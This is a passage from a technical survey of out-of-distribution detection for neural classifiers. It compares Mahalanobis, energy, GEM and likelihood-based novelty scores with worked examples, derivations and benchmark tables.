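More recent results show that the layer weights depend closely on the novelties used for tuning. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that tuning favoured early layers for microscope slides, middle layers for endoscopy videos and late layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for the same ImageNet classifier led to different weights. The tuned combination had an average AUROC of 98.4% on three medical tasks but 54.4% on ImageNet,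 where the plain score from the last layer reached 89.8%.

Most later work therefore dropped the tuned weights, and usually the extra layers as well. Altering the image also slows scoring, because it requires computing the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel. It is also hard to find a single layer that works better than the last one. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), which tested models that classify images without training on the classes in question, found that using one intermediate layer gave small and inconsistent gains at best.

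### Why small variances count most

Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which the features vary without correlation. Let $v_i$ be these directions and $\lambda_i$ the variance along each. The distance then becomes a simple sum:

$$D_c(x) = \sum_i \frac{\big(v_i \cdot (h(x) - \mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

In the example with trucks and cats, the directions are the two axes. A step of length 1 from the mean along the first axis adds 1/9 to the distance, while the same step along the second adds 4, which is 36 times as much.

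Dividing by the variance makes each direction contribute 1 on average for familiar inputs, so with 512 features a typical familiar input has a distance of about 512 from its own class. A small deviation can make a novel input stand out if it is along a direction in which familiar inputs hardly vary.

This makes the score sensitive to errors in the smallest variances. If the true variance along some direction is 0.01 but the training sample gives 0.001, that direction will add 10 on average to the score of a new familiar input, when it should add 1. With scarce data, such errors affect many directions. If there are fewer images than features, some directions have no variance. For example, 200 training images in ten classes give at most 190 directions with any variance, so with 512 features the formula divides by zero in at least 322 directions. Collecting more images does not always solve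 this, because a feature that never changes, or that duplicates another, also produces a direction with no variance.

According to *Igeood* (2022), the covariance matrix is often not of full rank, so a pseudo-inverse usually replaces its inverse and ignores the directions with zero variance. This is a strange choice for novelty detection, because an input can differ from every training image along one of those directions without changing its distance. Directions with tiny but non-zero variance can still keep their enormous weights.

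Shrinkage is a gentler remedy. It mixes the covariance matrix with a multiple of the identity matrix $I$:

$$\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1 - \gamma)\,\Sigma + \gamma\,\bar\lambda\, I$$

Here $\bar\lambda$ is the average variance over all directions, and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Every variance moves towards the average, so none is zero. In the example, the average is 4.625, and $\gamma = 0.1$ changes the variances from 9 and 0.25 to 8.56 and 0.69. A unit step along the second axis then adds 1.5 to the distance instead of 4. The Ledoit–Wolf method, a standard choice, calculates $\gamma$ from the training data, so it needs no manual tuning.

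Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues (2026), in *MM++*, replaced a pseudo-inverse of the covariance matrix with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and raised AUROC from 76.1% to 84.4%. Their setup favoured shrinkage because they joined the features of two layers, which enlarges the matrix, and some of their classes had few images. Their novel inputs were corrupted photographs of known classes, so the result may not carry over to new classes.

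### Testing the two assumptions

The Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others that classify equally well or better. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two transformers that classify ImageNet. SwinV2-B has an accuracy of 87.1% but accepted 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a collection of photographs of new classes screened to exclude ImageNet objects. A vision transformer (ViT) trained with "augreg", a combination of data augmentation and regularisation, has an accuracy of 84.5% but accepted only 31.3%.

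Müller and Hein suspected that SwinV2-B's features violated the Mahalanobis score's assumptions that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance.

Müller and Hein used the feature norm, the length of the feature vector, to test whether the features within each class follow a Gaussian distribution. In many dimensions, Gaussian vectors from one class nearly all have similar lengths, because the squared length is a sum of many terms whose fluctuations mostly cancel. With 1,024 independent Gaussian features of mean 0 and variance 1, almost every vector has a length between 30 and 34. When Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, the norms varied little within each class. The norms of the real training features varied far more, both within and between classes, with many extreme values. For the augreg model, the norms behaved roughly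 as expected for Gaussian features.

For the second assumption, they measured how far the variance of each class departs from the shared variance. They took the relative difference along a random direction, squared it, and averaged over directions and classes. The result is 0 if all classes have the same covariance. It was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for another transformer, DeiT3-B, and 0.05 for the augreg model. The square roots give a typical difference of about half the shared variance for SwinV2-B and about a fifth for the augreg model.

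Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, compared the covariance matrices of all 1,000 ImageNet classes in the features of a ViT and found that the differences between them were systematically larger than sampling error would produce. Some classes were more spread out than average in almost every direction, and others less so.

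### How small features pass as familiar

A shared variance is too large for compact classes and too small for spread-out ones. Suppose a single feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in class A, and a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 9 in class B. The shared variance is (1 + 81)/2 = 41. Inputs of 0 and 38 are equally unusual for their nearest classes, since each lies two standard deviations from the mean, of A and B respectively. But their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.1 and 7.9. The input of 0 appears familiar because class B inflates the shared variance.

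Müller and Hein found that in SwinV2-B, inputs with small feature norms had small Mahalanobis distances and inputs with large norms had large ones, whether the inputs were familiar or novel. Many of the novel images had small norms, and the detector accepted them as familiar. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the features of novel images and got worse when they shortened those features.

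The same pattern explains why the Mahalanobis score can accept images that should be easy to reject. A plain black or single-colour image has no edges or textures to activate the network, so its features are often small and it is accepted as familiar. Small features tend to produce small logits, so the energy score is more likely to reject such an image. Müller and Hein used an existing set of 17 tests with noise and other simple synthetic images, in which a detector fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis score failed 5 of the 17 on a ConvNeXtV2 network, 10 on SwinV2 and 14 on a ViT trained on captioned images.

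Their remedy is to scale every feature vector to length one before doing anything else:

$$\hat h(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert}$$

One correction computes the class means and the shared covariance from scaled training features, and scales the features of each new input the same way. With this change, all three networks passed all 17 tests. The share of NINCO images that SwinV2-B accepted fell from 58.2% to 31.3%.

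The scaled features also fit the assumptions better. For SwinV2-B, scaling reduced the deviation between class variances from 0.26 to 0.12. It also increased the number of classes with rejected familiar test images from 634 to 728, out of 1,000. A perfect fit would spread these rejections evenly across classes, but some classes would still have none by chance, because the test set has only about 50 images per class and the threshold rejects one in twenty. The ideal figure is therefore closer to 900 than 1,000.

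For the augreg model, the deviation was 0.05 both before and after scaling the features to length one. There was no problem to fix, and scaling made detection slightly worse. Scaling failed to help only three of the 44 ImageNet classifiers that Müller and Hein tested, and two of those were augreg models. This supports their diagnosis, and also shows that the feature norm can carry useful information, which scaling removes.

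### The relative Mahalanobis score

Near-OOD inputs cause a different problem, which can occur even if the Gaussian fit is perfect. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined how much each eigenvector contributed to the distance in a network trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 images as novelties. Novel images were clearly further from the class means than familiar ones along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the remaining directions, the two groups contributed about the same on average, but these directions made up so much of the total distance that they obscured the difference.

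For example, suppose two classes have means of −5 and 5 along one direction, novel inputs lie at 0, and the variance within each class is 1. Along this direction alone, novel inputs have a distance of 25 and familiar ones average 1, so almost any threshold in between separates them. Suppose we also add 400 directions along which familiar and novel inputs follow the same distribution. Each adds 1 to the distance on average, but the sum of the 400 terms has a standard deviation of 28. This is larger than the gap of 24 between the groups' average distances, and AUROC drops to about 73%.

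Ren and colleagues' correction uses a second Gaussian, fitted to all the training features without regard to class. If $D_0(x)$ is the distance to this background Gaussian, measured with its own mean and covariance, the relative Mahalanobis score is

$$R(x) = D_0(x) - \min_c D_c(x)$$

The class means coincide along the 400 uninformative directions, so the background Gaussian has the same mean and variance as each class there, and the terms in $D_0$ and $D_c$ cancel. Along the informative direction, the background variance is 26 because it includes the spread between the classes. This direction contributes 0 to $D_0$ for the novel inputs and about 1 for familiar ones, so subtracting $D_0$ barely changes the gap of about 24, and detection is practically perfect.

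The AUROCs on real data were as follows. In the DNA task, the novelties are sequences from new classes.

| Familiar and novel data | Network | Mahalanobis | Relative | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Trained from scratch | 88.49% | 89.71% | 89.27% |
| DNA | Trained from scratch | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
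| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, pretrained only | 67.19% | 79.91% | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | ViT, fine-tuned | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| DNA | BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

The correction helps most when a large model has been pretrained on other data but not yet fine-tuned on the classes in question. After fine-tuning, the plain score is slightly better on the CIFAR task. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't help to distinguish the classes, which would make the correction less necessary. DNA is an exception. On the DNA network trained from scratch, the plain score reached 66.19% early in training and then fell to 53.10% as the classifier became more accurate, while the relative score rose and levelled off. The relative score's advantage over MSP is much smaller than its advantage over the plain score, with MSP within a point of it in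 four of the five rows where both are available.

Low-variance directions can be informative, so discarding them is risky. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026) recomputed the distance from subsets of directions and found that one pretrained ViT detected novelties best when the distance used mainly low-variance directions.

Like a likelihood ratio in input space, the relative score treats novelties as coming from the background Gaussian rather than as spread uniformly. This Gaussian covers the same region as the training features but ignores the classes. Linderman and colleagues prove that, if the means of known and new classes all come from one Gaussian, the relative score closely follows the log-odds that an input belongs to a known class. The proof requires many examples per class, and class means that are far apart compared with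 the spread within a class. A new animal species among known ones fits this model well.

The relative score may miss a novelty that lies along a direction that doesn't distinguish the classes. Lying ten standard deviations out along such a direction adds 100 to both distances and nothing to the relative score. This may be why the correction lowered average AUROC from 83.5% to 62.9% on the medical tasks of Krumpl and colleagues. A change of scanner, for instance, could shift images of every class in the same way. They did not test this explanation.

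### Adjusting the scale instead of removing it

Scaling to length one helps some networks and slightly harms others, which suggests looking for something in between. Janiak and colleagues divide the feature vector by a power of its length:

$$h_\beta(x) = \frac{h(x)}{\lVert h(x) \rVert^{\beta}}$$

The direction stays the same and the new length is $\lVert h(x) \rVert^{1-\beta}$. Two vectors of length 4 and 16 would change as follows:

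| $\beta$ | New lengths | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8 and 64 | Exaggerates the difference |
| 0 | 4 and 16 | None (plain score) |
| 0.5 | 2 and 4 | Reduces the difference |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | Removes it (unit length) |
| 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.25 | Reverses the order |

The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and between sets of novel images, and for some it was negative. Finding it directly requires OOD data, so Janiak and colleagues looked for a guide that needs only familiar images. They combined two properties of the training features.

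The local dimension $m$ is the number of directions in which the data spread out around a typical point. It can be far smaller than the number of features. The data are locally two-dimensional if doubling the radius around a point takes in four times as many neighbours, and three-dimensional if it takes in eight times as many. Janiak and colleagues estimate $m$ from the distances to the 50 nearest neighbours.

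The spectral slope $s$ describes how quickly the within-class variances $\lambda_i$ fall off when sorted from largest to smallest. It comes from fitting a straight line to their logarithms against their rank. A steep slope means that some directions have far smaller variances than others.

Networks with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to accept fewer novel images. The slope plausibly contributes to this, given how much trouble tiny variances cause. To choose $\beta$ for one network, Janiak and colleagues compute the product for a range of values between −2 and 2 and take the most pronounced turning point inside the range, which is often a maximum rather than a minimum. They point out that a pattern between networks need not hold when $\beta$ changes within one network. The rule is therefore mainly empirical, with less theory behind it than the product's definition might suggest.

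On 12 transformers trained on ImageNet, the rule gave an average FPR95 of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for unit length and 37.2% for the plain score. The average gain over unit length is small, but the rule is useful where scaling to unit length makes detection worse. For one large ViT, unit length raised FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen $\beta$ brought it back to 25.3%. On one version of EVA02, another transformer, the rule did worse than unit length, with an FPR95 of 39.5% compared with 38.2%.

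### Nearest neighbours and ViM

Other feature-based scores do not assume that classes are Gaussian. The nearest-neighbour score is minus the distance from an input's features to those of the $k$-th closest training image, often after scaling the features to length one. It allows clusters of any shape, but the system must store individual training examples and search them for every input, which *ReMaD* (2026) notes can be demanding for large data sets. With 1,024 features, this means storing 1.3 billion numbers for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, whereas the class means and shared covariance need about two million. The score is also likely to be weaker for rare classes, which provide few neighbours. Using a version of ImageNet whose classes differ greatly in size, Hossain and colleagues measured an AUROC of 50.3% for nearest neighbours on one far-OOD set, against 93.5% for the plain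 Mahalanobis score. ViM instead finds the main directions in which the training features vary, and combines the energy score with the length of the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside them. It does not divide by each tiny variance separately, so one badly estimated direction cannot dominate the score.

### Several layers without tuned weights

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) returned to using several layers. With a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reported an average AUROC of 94.8% using features from two layers, compared with 92.7% using only the last layer. These figures are for a whole pipeline that includes a Mahalanobis distance. The final step trains a small network on familiar images, noise and house numbers, and one of the three test sets consists of other house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which was not used in training, the second layer added only 1.1 points.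 Each figure comes from a single run, so the evidence for a general benefit is weak.

Hossain et al. and Krumpl et al. use no OOD data for fitting. Both scale each layer's features to length one, join them into one long vector, and fit the class means and shared covariance to the result. This avoids layer weights. It can also catch an input whose features look ordinary at each layer but form a combination that no class produces, which adding up separate layer scores would miss.

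Krumpl and colleagues' version, PRISM, computes the Mahalanobis distance within the 512 main directions and multiplies it by the squared length of whatever lies outside them. Its AUROCs, next to those of the unit-length score from the last layer, were:

| Familiar data | Last layer, unit length | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.5% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet | 89.9% | 90.0% |
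| Microscope slides | 80.7% | 92.0% |
| Endoscopy videos | 71.7% | 92.6% |
| Brain MRI | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The additional layers made a large difference for slides and endoscopy but almost none for ImageNet, where Krumpl and colleagues used a ResNet-50. With a ViT trained on ImageNet, however, Hossain and colleagues found that average AUROC rose from 89.8% with the unit-length score to 92.2%. Most of the gain came from images of textures, where AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.0%. On photographs of plants and animals, AUROC fell slightly, from 98.8% to 98.4%.

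## A worked example in which the true density is known

With real photographs, nobody can compare a score with the true density of the familiar data, because nobody knows that density. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a case small enough to solve by hand. Each input is a single number $x$. Half of the familiar inputs come from a class with mean 2 and half from a class with mean −2, and both classes are Gaussian with variance 1. The density is therefore

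$$p(x) = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(e^{-(x-2)^2/2} + e^{-(x+2)^2/2}\right)$$

Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each class at every $x$, and softmax reproduces those probabilities from these two logits:

$$f_1(x) = 2x - 2 \qquad f_2(x) = -2x - 2$$

A single linear layer can compute them, so ordinary training could arrive at this classifier, and no classifier is more accurate. Here are its scores at four points, with $x$ itself serving as the only feature for the Mahalanobis score:

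| $x$ | Logits | MSP | Energy score | Mahalanobis score | Log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2, −2 | 0.5 | −1.31 | −4 | −2.92 |
| 2 | 2, −6 | 0.9997 | 2.00 | 0 | −1.61 |
| 4 | 6, −10 | 1.0000 | 6.00 | −4 | −3.61 |
| 8 | 14, −18 | 1.0000 | 14.00 | −36 | −19.61 |

The input at 8 is six standard deviations from the nearer class mean, and only about one familiar input in a billion lies that far out. Yet energy ranks it as the most familiar of the four inputs and ranks the typical input at 2 third.

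MSP is practically 1 for the last three inputs, so it can't usefully separate them. In exact arithmetic, MSP and energy rank every input identically, because both scores increase with the distance of $x$ from zero. They therefore have the same AUROC and FPR95, even though the energy scores are much more spread out.

The Mahalanobis score is right about the input at 8. It gives the inputs at 0 and 4 the same value, since both are two standard deviations from the nearer mean, but the density at 0 is twice as high as at 4 because both classes contribute to it there.

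The differences are starker once each score has a threshold that refuses 5% of familiar inputs:

| Score | Inputs refused |
|---|---|
| MSP, energy | Between −0.43 and 0.43 |
| Mahalanobis | Between −0.16 and 0.16, and beyond 3.84 on either side |
| Log density | Beyond 3.64 on either side |

Energy refuses only the gap between the classes and accepts everything outside it, however remote. The density score does the opposite.

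### The term that training leaves free

Expanding the squares in the density shows where the disagreement comes from. For the class with mean 2,

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-2)^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + (2x - 2)$$

and for the other class the bracket is $-2x-2$. The brackets are the two logits, and both classes share the term $-x^2/2$. Taking it outside the sum gives

$$S(x) = \log p(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 1.61$$

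The constant doesn't affect the ranking, but $x^2/2$ does. At $x = 8$ this term adds 32 to the score, which more than outweighs the very low density.

Cross-entropy training has no reason to remove this term, because the loss ignores the common level of an input's logits. Here are three sets of logits that give identical class probabilities everywhere:

| Logits | Energy score at 0, 2, 4 and 8 |
|---|---|
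| $2x-2$ and $-2x-2$ | −1.31, 2.00, 6.00, 14.00 |
| $-(x-2)^2/2$ and $-(x+2)^2/2$ | −1.31, 0.00, −2.00, −18.00 |
| Logs of the class probabilities | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Energy matches the log density apart from the constant in the middle row, and carries no information in the last row. All three rows have the same loss, so training a classifier better does not necessarily bring its energy score closer to the density.

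Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe energy as aligned with the density of the inputs. Their argument starts from the equation

$$\log p(x) = S(x) - \log Z$$

in which $Z$ is the same for every input and so can't change the ranking. The equation is correct, but its $p(x)$ is a density that they construct from the energy score, by exponentiating it and dividing by the total $Z$. It holds by definition for any classifier, whatever the training data look like. In the example with linear logits, $e^{S(x)}$ grows without limit in both directions, so $Z$ is infinite and the constructed density doesn't exist. Restricting $x$ to the range from −10 to 10 makes $Z$ finite, much as pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. But then 86% of the constructed probability lies within 1 of the two ends, where there is almost no data.

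The claim has spread anyway. *ETran* (2023), a method for estimating how well a pretrained network will transfer to a new task, treats the alignment as proved. *AutoCLIP* (2023), which tunes image classifiers that work from text descriptions, is more careful, noting that the density interpretation works best for classifiers trained with a loss that lowers the energy on the data and raises it elsewhere.

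### The novelties that suit energy

None of this makes energy a bad novelty score. A density is itself the ideal score when novelties are spread uniformly, and the example shows exactly which novelties energy suits instead. Dividing $p(x)$ by the density of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 cancels the term $x^2/2$, which leaves

$$S(x) = \log \frac{p(x)}{\mathcal{N}(x;\, 0, 1)} + \log 2$$

So energy is the ideal score when novel inputs follow a Gaussian centred between the two classes. Its AUROC is then about 86%, compared with about 72% for the true density. If the novel inputs are centred on 8 with the same variance, the AUROC of energy falls to nearly 0% and that of the density rises to nearly 100%.

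The same algebra applies to a network whose features $h$ are Gaussian within each class, with a shared covariance $\Sigma$. With logits of the corresponding linear form, energy exceeds the log density of the features by $\frac{1}{2}h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$ plus a constant, so it is the ideal score for novelties that are Gaussian around the origin of feature space. (Adding the same linear function of $h$ to every logit moves that centre, again without affecting the loss.) Novel images often have small features, as Müller and Hein observed, and so lie towards the origin. This probably explains why energy works on many real networks better than any alignment with density does.

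### Training a classifier to learn the density

The free term can also be put to use. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, train the common level of the logits to represent the density of the inputs, while the differences between logits continue to represent the classes. They call the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Its training maximises

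$$\log p_\theta(x, y) = \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \log p_\theta(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network. The first term on the right is the usual classification objective. The other is the log of the density constructed from the energy score, and maximising it is hard because nobody can compute $Z$ for images. Its gradient avoids $Z$ but needs samples from the model:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta S(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta S(x')\big]$$

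Each update raises the energy score of real images and lowers the score of images the model generates. The sampler generates an image by starting from noise or a stored earlier sample and repeatedly moving the pixels a little in the direction that raises $S$, adding noise each time. With the linear logits of the example, samples would drift far from zero, where the energy score is highest, and training would then lower the score there. If the network is flexible enough and the sampler accurate, this continues until the generated inputs are distributed like the real ones, when the increases and decreases cancel on average. In the example, the network would have learned to subtract $x^2/2$ from the score that the linear logits give.

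Each sampling step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, and the original method uses 20 per update. The sampling is also approximate, and training is unstable. Grathwohl and colleagues report that their models regularly diverged and that they had to restart training with a lower learning rate or more regularisation. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, against 95.8% for a standard classifier of the same type. Most of that loss came from leaving out batch normalisation, which alone cut the standard classifier's accuracy to 93.6%.

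What this bought in novelty detection was disappointing. These are AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, as one of the novel sets:

| Model and score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, log density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| JEM, MSP | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy | 91% | 87% | 78% |

The first two rows come from Grathwohl and colleagues and the last from Liu and colleagues. JEM's log density is its energy score minus a constant, so the first and last rows use the same formula on differently trained networks. A reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues asked why the formula worked so much better on the network not trained as a density model. JEM may have learned the density poorly. Or it may have learned something close to the density, and the density may be a poor score for these novelties.

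There is good evidence, at least, that the training is unreliable. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment twice with the original sampler and twice with a modified one. All four runs trained stably until they collapsed between epochs 115 and 132. With the original sampler, the best AUROC on house numbers was 56.8% in one run and 60.8% in the other, and several checkpoints were below 50%. Between epochs 65 and 85 of one run, accuracy fell only from 92.21% to 92.08%, while AUROC fell from 55.8% to 41.8%. Evidently the level of the logits can change a lot without much effect on classification, even when part of the loss is meant to control it.

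Later versions of JEM need less compute and are more stable, but according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), they either keep the sampling loop or replace it with a generator that needs adversarial training. Nearly all testing has been on images.

### GEM, a score that matches the density

Morteza and Li restore the missing term without retraining. They fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with a shared covariance, exactly as for the Mahalanobis score. Their score, GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), then adds up the contributions of all $K$ classes instead of keeping only the nearest:

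$$\text{GEM}(x) = \log \sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{-D_c(x)/2}$$

$D_c(x)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$. In the one-dimensional example, GEM is the energy score of the classifier in the middle row of the earlier table. Like the density, it ranks 0 above 4.

Their optimality lemma shows that thresholding GEM is equivalent to thresholding the density. Let $\beta = \sqrt{(2\pi)^d |\Sigma|}$ be the constant that normalises each Gaussian, where $d$ is the number of features. Then $\text{GEM}(x) = \log\big(K\beta\, p(x)\big)$, so accepting inputs with a density of at least $\lambda$ is the same as accepting those with a GEM score of at least $\log(K\beta\lambda)$. The proof is just this substitution. The lemma requires Gaussian classes with equal covariances and equal frequencies, although weighting each term by the frequency of its class removes the last requirement. For a neural network,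 $p$ is the density of the features, and the lemma assumes that the fitted means and covariance are the true ones.

"Optimal" also has a narrow meaning here. Morteza and Li define the ideal detector as one that thresholds the density of familiar inputs, which amounts to assuming that novel inputs are uniformly distributed. In their simulations, however, novel inputs come from a Gaussian centred on the origin, with the same covariance as the Gaussian classes of familiar inputs. Energy from the linear logits, not GEM, is the best possible score in this case.

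The simulations also show that GEM accepts more novel inputs as the number of dimensions rises from 100 to 1,000, with the distance between the class means and the origin held fixed. Morteza and Li attribute this to the curse of dimensionality. A more specific cause is the quadratic term, because each added dimension contributes random variation to an input's squared length, which here hardly helps to tell familiar inputs from novel ones. Energy computed from the linear logits leaves out the squared length, so added dimensions would not affect that score.

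On real images, the extra theory made almost no difference. Morteza and Li scored one CIFAR-100 classifier on six sets of novel images, with these averages:

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.41% | 75.53% |
| Energy | 73.60% | 79.56% |
| Mahalanobis | 57.01% | 82.70% |
| GEM | 57.03% | 82.67% |

GEM's FPR95 was 16.57 points lower than energy's, but the plain Mahalanobis score's was 16.59 points lower. The improvement therefore comes from measuring distances in feature space, and summing over the classes adds nothing. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, GEM had an FPR95 of 37.21% and the Mahalanobis score 36.96%, both worse than energy at 33.01%. GEM and Mahalanobis were within a point of each other on every data set. On one set of cropped scenes, both accepted more than 98% of the novel images with the CIFAR-100 classifier.

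They are so close because the nearest class dominates the sum. GEM can't be lower than the term for that class, and it is highest when all $K$ classes are equally near:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\min_c D_c(x) \;\le\; \text{GEM}(x) \;\le\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\min_c D_c(x) + \log K$$

With 100 classes, the largest possible bonus is $\log K = 4.6$, and an input gets it only if it is equally far from all 100 class means. If only two classes are close enough to matter and the squared distance to one is 10 more than to the other, the farther class adds only 0.007. In a network with 512 Gaussian features, half the squared distance from a familiar input to its own class averages 256, with a standard deviation of 16. GEM and the Mahalanobis score can rank two inputs differently only when their halved squared distances differ by less than 4.6, and usually the difference must be much smaller.

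Two scores can differ by a bounded amount and still rank inputs differently. Ray uses the same inequality to argue that thresholding the smallest Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to thresholding the density. The inputs at 0 and 4 are a counterexample, because they have the same smallest distance but one has twice the density of the other.

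## Why a likelihood can be higher for unfamiliar data

In the one-dimensional example, a formula gave the density, and rejecting inputs with low density correctly excluded the most remote ones. For photographs, a model has to learn the density from training images. The learned density is often higher for images unlike the training data than for the training data themselves. This is called the likelihood paradox, and it can make a likelihood score far worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images.

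### Models that give an image a density

A normalizing flow is a network that reversibly turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$ with equally many values. Training makes the vectors of the training images resemble samples from a standard Gaussian. The density of an image then follows from the rule for recoding data, extended to many dimensions:

$$\log p(x) = \log \mathcal{N}(f(x);\, 0, I) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

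The last term, the volume term, measures how much the network stretches the space around $x$.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each value in an image from the values before it. An image's log density is the sum of the log probabilities the model gave to its actual values. A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates images from short random codes and typically gives only a lower bound on the density. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images in many small steps. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a diffusion model can also be treated as a flow, which makes its density computable.

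Training raises the density around the training images. Because a density must integrate to one over all possible images, raising it there lowers it elsewhere, so one would expect unfamiliar images to have a lower density.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this expectation with a flow called Glow. They reported bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher density. An ideal compressor based on the model would need roughly this many bits per value.

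| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST, test | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |

Under the model trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers take 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 test images. Each image has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Each bit is a factor of two, so the model gives a typical house-number image a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The clothing images have only 784 values, and the gap for them is about 880 bits.

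Nearly the whole distribution of scores shifts, so a few odd images are not responsible. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same with PixelCNN and a VAE. House numbers also scored higher than faces under a Glow model trained on CelebA, and higher than ImageNet photographs under one trained on ImageNet. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models barely changed the result. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single colour scored highest, needing only 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

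The paradox runs in one direction only. A Glow trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than house numbers.

### Less variance around the same mean

A flow's log density is the sum of a Gaussian term and a volume term, and either could raise the likelihood of unfamiliar data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of house numbers scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the Gaussian term, as they should, but much higher on the volume term. They then trained a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every input. House numbers still scored higher, so unfamiliar data can get a higher likelihood even when the volume term doesn't vary.

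To explain the constant-volume result, they approximated the log density around the mean image by a quadratic function. Let $p$ be the model's density, $\Sigma_{\text{ID}}$ and $\Sigma_{\text{OOD}}$ the covariance matrices of the familiar and novel images, and $A$ the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p$ at the mean. If both sets of images have the same mean, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\big[A\,(\Sigma_{\text{OOD}} - \Sigma_{\text{ID}})\big]$$

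CIFAR-10 and SVHN have similar means, and the log density curves downwards from its centre, so the data set with less variance scores higher on average. Summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, the variances of the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, but only 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. House numbers therefore lie closer to the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution than most CIFAR-10 photographs do. If this explanation is right, reducing an image's contrast should also raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues moved pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihoods of both data sets rose.

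The quadratic approximation is only accurate near the mean, and most photographs are far from it. For a Gaussian model, however, the log density is exactly quadratic, so no approximation is needed. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels and got an AUROC of 2% against house numbers. A model therefore doesn't have to be a deep network to assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data.

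### A perfect density can rank novelties higher

A model that has learned the density perfectly can still produce the paradox, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, show. Let $p$ now be the true ID density and $q$ the OOD density. The argument uses two standard quantities:

$$H(q) = -\mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)] \qquad \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

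The entropy $H(q)$ is higher for more varied data. The KL divergence measures how different $q$ is from $p$. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. Adding the two gives minus the average log density of the novel data under $p$, while the average for familiar data is $-H(p)$. The gap between them is therefore

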